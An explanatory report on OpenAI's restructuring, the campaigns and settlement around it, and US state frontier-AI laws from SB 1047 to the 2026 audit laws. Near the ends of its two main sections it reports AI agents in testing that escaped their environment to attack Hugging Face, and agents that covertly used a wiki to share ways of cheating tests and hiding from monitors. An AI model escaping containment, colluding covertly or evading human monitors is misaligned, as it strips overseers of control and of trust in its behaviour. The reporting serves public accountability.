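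OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 its leaders decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. Campaigners later described the subsidiary's safeguards in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025). The nonprofit's board, most of whose members had to be independent, had full control of the subsidiary. The subsidiary's investors and employees all signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their own returns. The nonprofit would govern any AGI that OpenAI built, and Microsoft, a key investor, had no right to it under its contract with the company. OpenAI also promised in its Charter, a published statement of principles, to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

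According to *The OpenAI Files* (2025), the subsidiary's investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. Someone who had put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Such a cap would hardly matter in an ordinary start-up, but OpenAI's leaders expected that success would create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company", in which case most of the money would go to the nonprofit.

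### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The PBC would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would own some of the PBC's shares and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. In January 2025, news reports valued those shares at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

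The duties of a public benefit corporation's (PBC's) directors are much closer to those of a company's directors than a charity's. They have to balance the public purpose against the shareholders' financial interests, and only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong. Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out in May that no shareholder had successfully enforced a PBC's public purpose in any reported Delaware case, although the law was more than ten years old. Attorneys general supervise charities, so under the plan they would have lost nearly all their authority over OpenAI's business.

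OpenAI argued that it needed the change to raise money, since its rivals could offer investors and employees ordinary shares. Investors had also reportedly disliked the nonprofit's control since November 2023, when its board briefly dismissed Sam Altman, as *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* recounts. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round in early 2025, could reduce its investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI also said the plan would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history.

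The critics replied that raising money was not the charity's purpose. They asked readers to imagine that a nonprofit devoted to keeping nuclear technology safe had sold its control over the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. They argued that nobody would have said it was pursuing its mission, however large the sum.

### Petition, letters and dossier

The first organised opposition came mostly from outside the two groups. LatinoProsperity, a nonprofit that tries to build wealth in the Latino community, and the San Francisco Foundation raised concerns with Bonta in January 2025. On 9 April they led more than 50 Californian nonprofits, foundations and unions, including the California Teamsters, in a petition, as the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* reported. Some nonprofit leaders compared OpenAI with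 the charitable health-care providers that became businesses in the 1990s, a process that governments stepped in to regulate.

The petitioners were mainly concerned with charitable money. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the coalition asked Bonta to halt the conversion until the funds were back in nonprofit hands, and said that up to $300 billion was at stake. That figure was the whole company's valuation at the time, so it was an upper limit on the nonprofit's share, not an estimate of it.

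Later that month a second group published the Not For Private Gain letter, addressed to both attorneys general. Its lead authors included Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, Nathan Calvin of Encode, and Tyler Whitmer of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They cared most about OpenAI's nonprofit keeping control of the company, and argued that no sale price could compensate it for losing that control, because money could no longer buy comparable influence over how companies develop AGI.

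The petition and the letter were parallel campaigns with separate organisers and different priorities, but AI safety advocates and tech-accountability watchdogs both signed the letter. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the extinction statement, and Margaret Mitchell, who had criticised the pause letter. The Tech Oversight Project also signed, as did Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had complained to the FTC about OpenAI in 2023.

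They could do this because the letter required so little agreement about AI. According to a footnote, a commercial company might in principle build AGI responsibly, but OpenAI should keep the stricter promises it had made. The letter also listed specific legal safeguards instead of relying on a vague word like "safety". A signatory who thought AGI was decades away could still want a charity to obey its founding documents.

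On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, wrote that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. OpenAI also confirmed that it would remove the caps on profits. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

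The letter welcomed the announcement but questioned whether "control" would mean much. Even if the nonprofit chose the PBC's directors, they would have the same legal duty to weigh profits as directors chosen by investors. If the nonprofit dismissed a director for putting profit first, the successor would have the same duty and might have to make the same decision. The letter therefore asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI write the priority of the mission into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding document. It also called for the nonprofit to have the power to dismiss directors and executives, or an equally strong way to enforce the mission.

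The next effort was joint from the start. On 18 June the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published *The OpenAI Files*, a website that compiled more than 200 sources on four areas of concern: the restructuring, the chief executive's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. Nolan (2025) noted in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that the press had already published much of the information. The site was useful mainly because it put the record in one place for officials and reporters. The two groups said they had taken no funding from Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owned a rival, or from OpenAI's other competitors.

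The Tech Oversight Project and the Midas Project had different reasons for publishing the OpenAI Files. In Tech Oversight's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), its representative Sacha Haworth treated OpenAI as one more large company that could not be trusted, and urged lawmakers to be as wary of it as they had learned to be of other big technology companies. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that the restructuring might deprive every reader of "a slice of the future", and was more concerned with OpenAI's unusual obligation to the public, which would matter most if the company succeeded in building AGI.

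The broadest cooperation came on 4 August, with an open letter to OpenAI. According to Encode (2025), the organisers were the Midas Project, Not For Private Gain's lead authors and EyesOnOpenAI, a newly named coalition of Californian nonprofits, foundations and unions. More than 100 prominent people and organisations signed at first, and the total later passed 10,000. Futurism's *Demand and Deliver* described the seven points on which the signatories wanted answers, including whether OpenAI would still have a legal duty to put humanity before profit. The letter was easier to sign than a detailed proposal would have been, because signatories were asking for openness about the deal and did not have to agree on its terms.

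### The subpoenas

In the letter of 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers had already linked the petitioners' objections to Musk's campaign. Musk had first sued the company in early 2024, claiming that its leaders "stole a charity". At the time of the letter, OpenAI's representatives were also writing to individual members of the coalition about a partnership built on "trust, transparency, and shared goals".

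That summer OpenAI began sending subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to nonprofits that had criticised it. On 19 August, two weeks after the open letter, a man came to Johnston's door with legal documents. Johnston, who was travelling in California, soon learned that OpenAI had hired a process server from a firm called Smoking Gun Investigations, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

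At least seven organisations received subpoenas. They included safety groups (the Future of Life Institute, Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology), the San Francisco Foundation, and Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses. The Midas Project and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, a group formed to oppose the restructuring, also received them.

OpenAI wanted to know who funded these groups and whether they had dealt with Musk. Johnston said the company had also demanded records of his contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former employees about the restructuring. Calvin said it had asked Encode for communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill with no obvious connection to Musk's lawsuit.

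Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas in October. He said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and that other organisations had started campaigning against it soon after Musk sued, so OpenAI had reason to ask whether Musk was funding or coordinating the opposition. This was a fair question to put to the Future of Life Institute, since the Musk Foundation had been a major donor. Suspicion about Musk was a much weaker reason to pursue a Californian community foundation, and it hardly explains OpenAI's interest in SB 53. Encode and the Midas Project both denied taking Musk's money. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

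It is less clear that the subpoenas drew the groups together. They gave very different organisations the same grievance, and Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, which had not been subpoenaed, told NBC News that OpenAI intended to intimidate its critics. But the Files and the August letter came before Johnston's subpoena, so they cannot have been a response to it. The groups also soon disagreed about the settlement.

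### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after it made 20 concessions to Jennings and Bonta and they said they would not object. Its agreement with California, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is a contract that neither side can end without the other's consent.

| Demand | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
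| Halt the restructuring | Petition; April letter | Refused |
| Put the mission before profit in every decision | April and May letters; the Files | Partly met: only for safety and security |
| Keep the nonprofit in control | April and May letters | Partly met: it appoints the PBC's directors, can remove them and can stop a release, but no longer manages the business |
| Let public officials enforce the mission | April and May letters | Partly met: the attorneys general supervise the nonprofit and can enforce the agreed terms |
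| Keep the caps on profits | April letter; the Files | Refused: the nonprofit received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more |
| Reserve AGI for the nonprofit | April letter | Refused |
| Keep the promise to stop competing and assist | April letter | Partly met: the Charter still states it, but the PBC's certificate of incorporation does not |
| Have a mostly independent board with enough staff and information | April letter | Partly met: the PBC must supply resources, but its own board decides which directors are independent |
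| Disclose the terms | August letter | Partly met: both attorneys general published terms, but some of the underlying documents remained secret |

The most valuable concession was a rule that the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety or security. The nonprofit also kept its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board.

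This control could turn out to be weak in several ways. Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be supervising themselves. Other shareholders could dismiss PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. The nonprofit's special rights last only as long as it holds a particular class of shares, and its own board may decide to give them up. Experts and advocates told CalMatters that the for-profit company could end up in control in numerous ways, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

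The nonprofit that supervises OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) will receive additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. It therefore stands to gain from rapid growth even when caution would serve the public better.

The settlement gave safety advocates more of what they wanted than it gave the watchdogs. It protected decisions about releasing dangerous models from profit considerations, but left OpenAI free to weigh profit in other decisions, such as those on lobbying. It also removed the caps that would have sent extraordinary wealth to a charity. Weissman called the restructuring "impermissible" on the day it took effect. In November, in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Hedley, Whitmer, Calvin and a colleague called it "a substantial improvement" on the original plan but still considered it contrary to the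 charity's mission. They thanked EyesOnOpenAI, former employees and both attorneys general.

### Who changed OpenAI's plan?

Only the attorneys general had an official power to oppose the transaction on the public's behalf, and both were investigating before the campaigns became prominent. Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024. By January 2025 Bonta's office had asked OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, according to The Markup (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice attributes OpenAI's reversal in May to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials, who have an obvious interest in taking the credit. OpenAI may have preferred to say that it had also listened to civic leaders, rather than admit that regulators had forced the change.

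The best evidence of the campaigners' influence is that the October terms resemble their May letter. They had asked for the PBC's certificate of incorporation to give the mission priority, and it does, though only for safety and security. They had also asked for a power to remove directors, which the nonprofit has, and pressed for the Charter, which a lawyer in Jennings's office later described as "one of the key concessions". Still, Jennings had hired independent counsel and a financial adviser, and competent charity lawyers might have reached the same ideas on their own.

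Musk's part in this is harder to judge. He tried to buy OpenAI early in 2025. Not For Private Gain noted that the Financial Times had reported that February that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by him. OpenAI's leaders therefore had their own reason to let a friendly nonprofit choose the directors, and may have given up less by doing so than it appeared. The takeover threat does not explain the restrictions on safety decisions as easily.

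Musk was also a liability for the other critics, because his presence made it easy for OpenAI to portray charities and former employees as his helpers. He and Meta, which had written to Bonta in 2024, were competitors who would benefit if OpenAI struggled to raise money. Futurism's *Structural Failure* observed that the plan's opponents shared a strategy but had wildly different motives.

Investors pushed for fewer restrictions, but their impatience may have strengthened the attorneys general's position. SoftBank's money depended on a deadline, so a long court battle would have put that money at risk, and OpenAI had less to lose from a commitment about safety decisions than from delay. The investors did get the profit caps removed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that, on the day of the settlement, Altman called a stock-market listing "the most likely path" for the company.

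Bonta also had concerns that neither safety advocates nor watchdogs had made central to their campaigns, including whether OpenAI would stay in California. Altman personally assured him that it would stay and expand there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path*. The first commitment in California's agreement, listed before any on control or safety, is to keep both headquarters in the state.

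On this evidence, the attorneys general deserve most of the credit for the power the nonprofit still has. The campaigners probably made it politically harder for them to approve the original plan, and certainly supplied them with detailed legal arguments. But it is hard to name a term that OpenAI accepted because safety advocates and watchdogs worked together. The two groups had begun separate efforts before they cooperated closely, and OpenAI made its largest public concession in May, before the Files and the August letter.

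### The first year under the agreement

Musk kept fighting the restructuring, and his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" (Bloomberg, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). Musk asked a federal court in Oakland to reverse the restructuring, remove Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026).

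The jury answered only the questions about timing and never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) explains. Musk announced an appeal. The part of the case about whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law when raising money was still unresolved after the verdict.

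The trial did give the other critics useful testimony. Kolter said that his committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay models twice, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He reported no resistance from the company. This is the best public evidence that the nonprofit has real power over safety. Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring. He described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

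The nonprofit faced a more serious challenge in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology examined the company's record under the agreement. They wrote in Not For Private Gain (2026) that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but had advised that there was no need to stop it. The public did not know whether anybody had told Kolter's committee. The two groups also could not find evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee supervise a company with thousands of staff.

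The two groups judged or presumed OpenAI compliant on most of the agreed terms. They called it "potentially noncompliant" on three: considering only the mission in safety decisions, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and having a mostly independent PBC board. They often had to make presumptions because OpenAI had not published the relevant documents. By then, the nonprofit's shares were worth close to $200 billion, and it planned to give away at least $1 billion over the following year.

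OpenAI met one outstanding obligation on 9 September, when it named Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, as the second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board. Many safety advocates had reason to be pleased, since he shares their main concern. But the *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the settlement, said the timing looked like a public-relations move. It also pointed out that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still served both organisations, so the appointment did not resolve campaigners' concerns about conflicts of interest.

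On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had investigated the incident openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that Bonta was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (The Vanguard, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

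The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) names both the PBC and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, among the defendants. Thirteen months earlier, Bonta had relied on the nonprofit to keep the business safe. He brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies that have never been charities.

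## State laws on frontier AI: from California's SB 1047 to the laws of 2026

When Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, California already had a law written for frontier developers, SB 53. It was a milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. AI safety groups and an organisation concerned with corporate power jointly sponsored both bills. Legislators in New York and Illinois later passed similar bills, and California added two laws on AI auditing in 2026.

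In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author. Outside organisations can sponsor the bill, which usually means they help draft it and lobby for it. Legislative committees publish lists of the organisations that support the bill, oppose it, or would change their position if the author amended it.

### SB 1047 and its three sponsors

State senator Scott Wiener aimed SB 1047 at models that did not exist yet. By June 2024, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. The most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth as much computation. Developers of the larger models would have had four main duties:

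- Before training, they had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and misuse, and make sure they could shut it down.
- Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure costing at least $500 million. If the risk was unreasonable, they could not release it.
- From 2028, they needed a certificate from an outside auditor whom the state had accredited.
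- They had to report safety incidents to a new state office within 72 hours.

The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations.

Two of the three sponsors, Encode and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, were safety organisations. The third was Economic Security California Action, part of a national group that campaigns for guaranteed incomes and against concentrated corporate power. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* confirms that it was a full co-sponsor. Its director, Teri Olle, argued for the bill much as a watchdog would, saying in a California Senate press release that it was time to "hold Big Tech accountable for their outsized influence and unchecked power".

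The bill's three sponsors came from more than one social circle. *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with AI safety advocates, credits all three with much of the bill's detail and support, though its author had previously heard of only the Center for AI Safety.

Economic Security California Action was especially interested in CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that the bill would have created for research and for people who could not afford to compete with large developers. When the state senate passed the bill in May, Economic Security California Action (2024) mentioned CalCompute directly under the headline of its statement. The June text also required developers and cloud operators to publish uniform prices and barred them from setting prices or access in anticompetitive ways. These rules addressed the power of cloud companies, which the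 Zero Trust groups had complained about in 2023, and had little to do with catastrophe.

Few watchdogs other than the sponsors took part. The roughly 40 supporters in June 2024 were mostly AI safety groups, research organisations and small technology companies, along with the service workers' union SEIU California and a few progressive groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, and the local group Oakland Privacy would support the bill only if Wiener amended it.

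### Open models and small firms

The objection most likely to divide critics of large technology companies concerned open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers set during training) so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. A university or start-up can build on a powerful open model without renting access from the company that trained it. If legal risk made developers stop releasing weights, these users would depend more heavily on a few large companies.

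The California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 1047 would have this effect because developers could be liable for uses they had no control over. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the committee that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players". Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists other critics, including Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation Fast.AI, and the AI Alliance, a group that promotes openness in AI. TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly* reports that OpenAI and the members of Congress Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren also opposed the bill.

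The argument resembled the watchdogs' own warning that licensing and audits can protect large companies from small ones. But now much of the industry was making it, and most of the registered opponents were trade associations. Watchdogs therefore had reason to be suspicious of the argument, though it could still be right.

The bill's supporters replied that a start-up able to spend $100 million on training a single model was hardly small. Committee staff added that the duty to shut down a model applied only to copies the developer controlled, so people who downloaded an open model did not need to worry about a hidden "kill switch". Open-source developers would have a seat on the board overseeing the law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also claimed that the bill would take "significant steps towards leveling the playing field for academics and startups", presumably through CalCompute.

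The reply was convincing about small firms that trained their own models, but less so about open models. A developer still had to take reasonable precautions against harm from altered versions of its model, unless somebody had retrained it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the minimum for the original model to be covered. Committee staff doubted that developers could take such precautions. OpenAI's guidance suggested that 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), could begin to change a model's behaviour, whereas GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. A company that had published its weights also couldn't monitor users or withdraw their access, as it could if it had kept the weights private.

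The burden would have fallen first on large companies that released open models, and only indirectly on the small firms using them. Safety advocates could regard that as the purpose of the bill, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are published, but an anti-monopoly group had more reason to hesitate.

Wiener made concessions, replacing possible criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowing the attorney general's powers, but Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Watchdogs had often asked for rules about such uses, so the second objection might have appealed to them, but it did not persuade Olle's organisation. In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular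 AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Olle said Newsom had forfeited the country's "most promising opportunity" for responsible guardrails.

### What SB 53 kept and what it lost

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, and the Secure AI Project, another safety organisation, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor.

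SB 53's provisions on whistleblower protection and CalCompute came from SB 1047, so the sponsors did not add them to win over new allies. When Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025, it contained little else. In July he added transparency rules, drawing on a report by experts whom Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047 (Encode AI, 2025).

The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property. These developers must also publish a risk summary with each new model. All developers whose models exceed the 10²⁶ threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

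SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks, but it does not set a standard for doing so well. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called this "a very light-touch approach". The law omits SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model, shutdown requirement, oversight board, checks on cloud customers and clause on fair prices.

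Wiener made further cuts during the summer of 2025. He removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the main duties. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, though they still had to send the state confidential summaries.

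Whistleblower protection also became narrower. Such protection matters because existing Californian law mainly covers employees who report that their employer has broken the law, and a company can make a dangerous decision about AI without breaking any law. SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed protection for contractors, so an outside tester who finds a serious problem cannot rely on it. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers.

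CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, survived as a plan. A consortium of 14 people must report by January 2027 on how the state could build and run it, preferably within the University of California. Three seats are for labour organisations and three for people such as ethicists and consumer advocates. Watchdogs could help design a public alternative to the dominant cloud companies, but the legislature still had to fund both the cluster and the consortium.

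### Did these provisions widen the coalition?

The coalition had grown by September 2025, when more than 50 organisations supported SB 53. They included several watchdogs absent from the June 2024 list: Tech Oversight California, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the Center for Digital Democracy and TechEquity Action. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, had also joined, as had several parents' groups, the California Federation of Labor Unions, and two AI safety groups, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project. Oakland Privacy had moved from conditional to full support.

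CalCompute and whistleblower protection are unlikely to explain most of this growth, since SB 1047 had offered both, and its whistleblower protection was broader. CalCompute is more likely to have attracted Economic Security California Action in the first place. Whistleblower protection probably mattered to the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers and had not backed SB 1047 by June 2024.

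Other explanations are at least as plausible for the rest. SB 53 was milder and had a governor's expert report behind it, so supporting it carried less risk. Some of the groups had also worked together against OpenAI's restructuring that year. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published the OpenAI Files three weeks before Wiener expanded SB 53. The lists don't show which explanation is right, and comparing them may exaggerate the change because the 2024 list dates from about two months before the final vote on SB 1047.

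Not every kind of watchdog joined. Most of the newcomers work on privacy, children or labour. Public Citizen, the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project are on neither list. The main group in the coalition working on market power was Economic Security California Action, which had been there from the beginning.

Some supporters may also have endorsed a stronger text than the one Newsom signed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) already named TechEquity Action as a supporter in its July analysis. In September, committee staff warned that organisations might not have had time to reconsider their positions after the latest cuts to the bill.

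Anthropic also supported SB 53, and appears on the same list of supporters as the watchdog Tech Oversight California. Its endorsement might have put watchdogs off, since the bill was weak and Anthropic told legislators that it would "formalize practices" the company and many competitors already followed. But Anthropic's best argument, which a watchdog could accept, was that without a law, competition would give developers growing reasons to disclose less. OpenAI, which preferred national rules, was not on the list.

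The opponents had changed one of their arguments. In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce had worried about SB 1047's effect on start-ups. In 2025 it joined two technology trade groups in objecting that SB 53 exempted small developers, which they said could also build dangerous models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. The three groups called their position consistent, and the governor's experts had also advised against thresholds based on a company's size. Still, legislators could hardly satisfy both complaints, because a law that covered small developers would burden start-ups.

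### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was initially tougher than SB 53. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote it, and Encode also worked on it. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, gave contractors whistleblower protection, and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The final version kept the 72-hour deadline but lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The act takes effect in January 2027.

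In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which includes the audit requirement that Wiener had given up. The bill largely copies SB 53, but from 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), which compares the Illinois bill with California's proposals, auditors may see whatever material they reasonably need, and the developer must publish a summary of their findings. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker signalled that he would sign it.

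The companies' support is easier to understand given the audits' limits. Auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law, which mostly means following a framework that the developer wrote. They also examine its internal controls and can recommend improvements, but they cannot stop a release, and the company chooses and pays them. Accountable Tech and its partners had distrusted this kind of arrangement in 2023, although access to internal records makes it considerably stronger than a company's own report.

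### California's audit laws of 2026

California took a different approach with SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored SB 813.

McNerney's first version would have been hard for either group to accept. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that a developer would have had civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system if a private body had certified the system. The Future of Life Institute wanted strict liability for the most advanced systems. Watchdogs had long warned about auditors who are too friendly to the companies they inspect, and under this version a developer could have paid for the inspection that shielded it from lawsuits.

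By May 2025, the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described a weaker rule, under which courts would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) shows that McNerney had rewritten the bill around a state standards commission by January 2026. Under the July amendments, an audit would be relevant evidence in a lawsuit but would not decide the case.

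The commission is to write minimum standards, which help auditors judge whether a system complies with state law, and advanced standards, which identify systems that go well beyond what the law requires. Specialist auditors called independent verification organisations would apply the advanced standards. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described the commission's standards as voluntary, and neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

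The two laws could still make a later requirement easier to pass. Trade groups had opposed AB 1405 itself partly by arguing that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no settled standards or discipline. Legislators had proposed audits in at least half a dozen bills over two years and enacted none, and committee staff suggested that the lack of an established profession was the main reason. Once the state has standards and a list of registered auditors, companies will find that objection harder to repeat.

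Bauer-Kahan also presented the laws in terms that both groups could use. MLex quotes her as saying that they would protect communities from AI harms and from "unchecked power in the hands of a few companies". Rohit Chopra, the new head of the agency chosen to house the commission, had run the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and served at the FTC. Watchdogs could expect him to defer less to technology companies than a typical official would.

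The positions registered on SB 813 in July 2026 show no split between safety groups and watchdogs. The Alliance for Secure AI supported the bill, as did Oakland Privacy, the Transparency Coalition and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Encode and the Secure AI Project would support it if McNerney amended it. Encode objected that the governor would appoint too many commissioners and asked that the legislature choose a meaningful share. McNerney agreed to let the leaders of each house appoint one of the seven commissioners, with one appointee representing civil society and the other representing workers.

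Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had registered a position by then, so any later support from them before the signing cannot explain how the groups had lined up. Both companies favoured outside audits more generally. They had backed the Illinois bill, and in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of powerful models by qualified third parties. That may have reduced resistance in the legislature, but TechNet, a technology trade group, still opposed SB 813, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted changes.

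Many of SB 53's supporters registered no position on SB 813, including Economic Security California Action, Tech Oversight California, TechEquity Action and the state's labour federation. They may have thought a voluntary scheme was not worth their time, or had more urgent bills to work on. Both houses passed the final version of SB 813 on 30 August, by 67 votes to 6 and 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in early September, as CIO Dive reported, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* dates the latter to 9 September.

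| Bill | Sponsors | Opponents and company supporters | Core duty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action | Against: trade groups, OpenAI | Assess the most powerful models and withhold any that pose an unreasonable risk | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | Against: trade groups. For: Anthropic | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Signed, September 2025 |
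| RAISE Act (New York) | Legislators Bores and Gounardes, with help from Encode | Against: trade groups | As SB 53, but report within 72 hours | Signed with lower penalties, December 2025; in force January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Legislators Didech and Edly-Allen | For: OpenAI, Anthropic | As SB 53, plus annual independent audits | Passed the legislature, May 2026; audits from 2028 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Fathom (SB 813) | Against SB 813: TechNet; California Chamber of Commerce unless amended | Set standards for AI audits and register auditors; no duty on developers to hire one | Signed, September 2026 |

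### The incidents the laws missed

In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, Sen. Jerry McNerney said that week's news about AI agents had shown real threats to humanity. Two days before the signing, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) described how agents being tested at OpenAI had turned a little-used programming site into a message board. Over about two months, they made more than 15,000 edits, exchanging advice on how to cheat in the tests and hide from human monitors. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

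Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover" the wiki episode or the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was preparing a voluntary system for disclosing such incidents, but Johnston wanted legislators to expand the existing laws so that the public would learn of the next one, whichever company was responsible.

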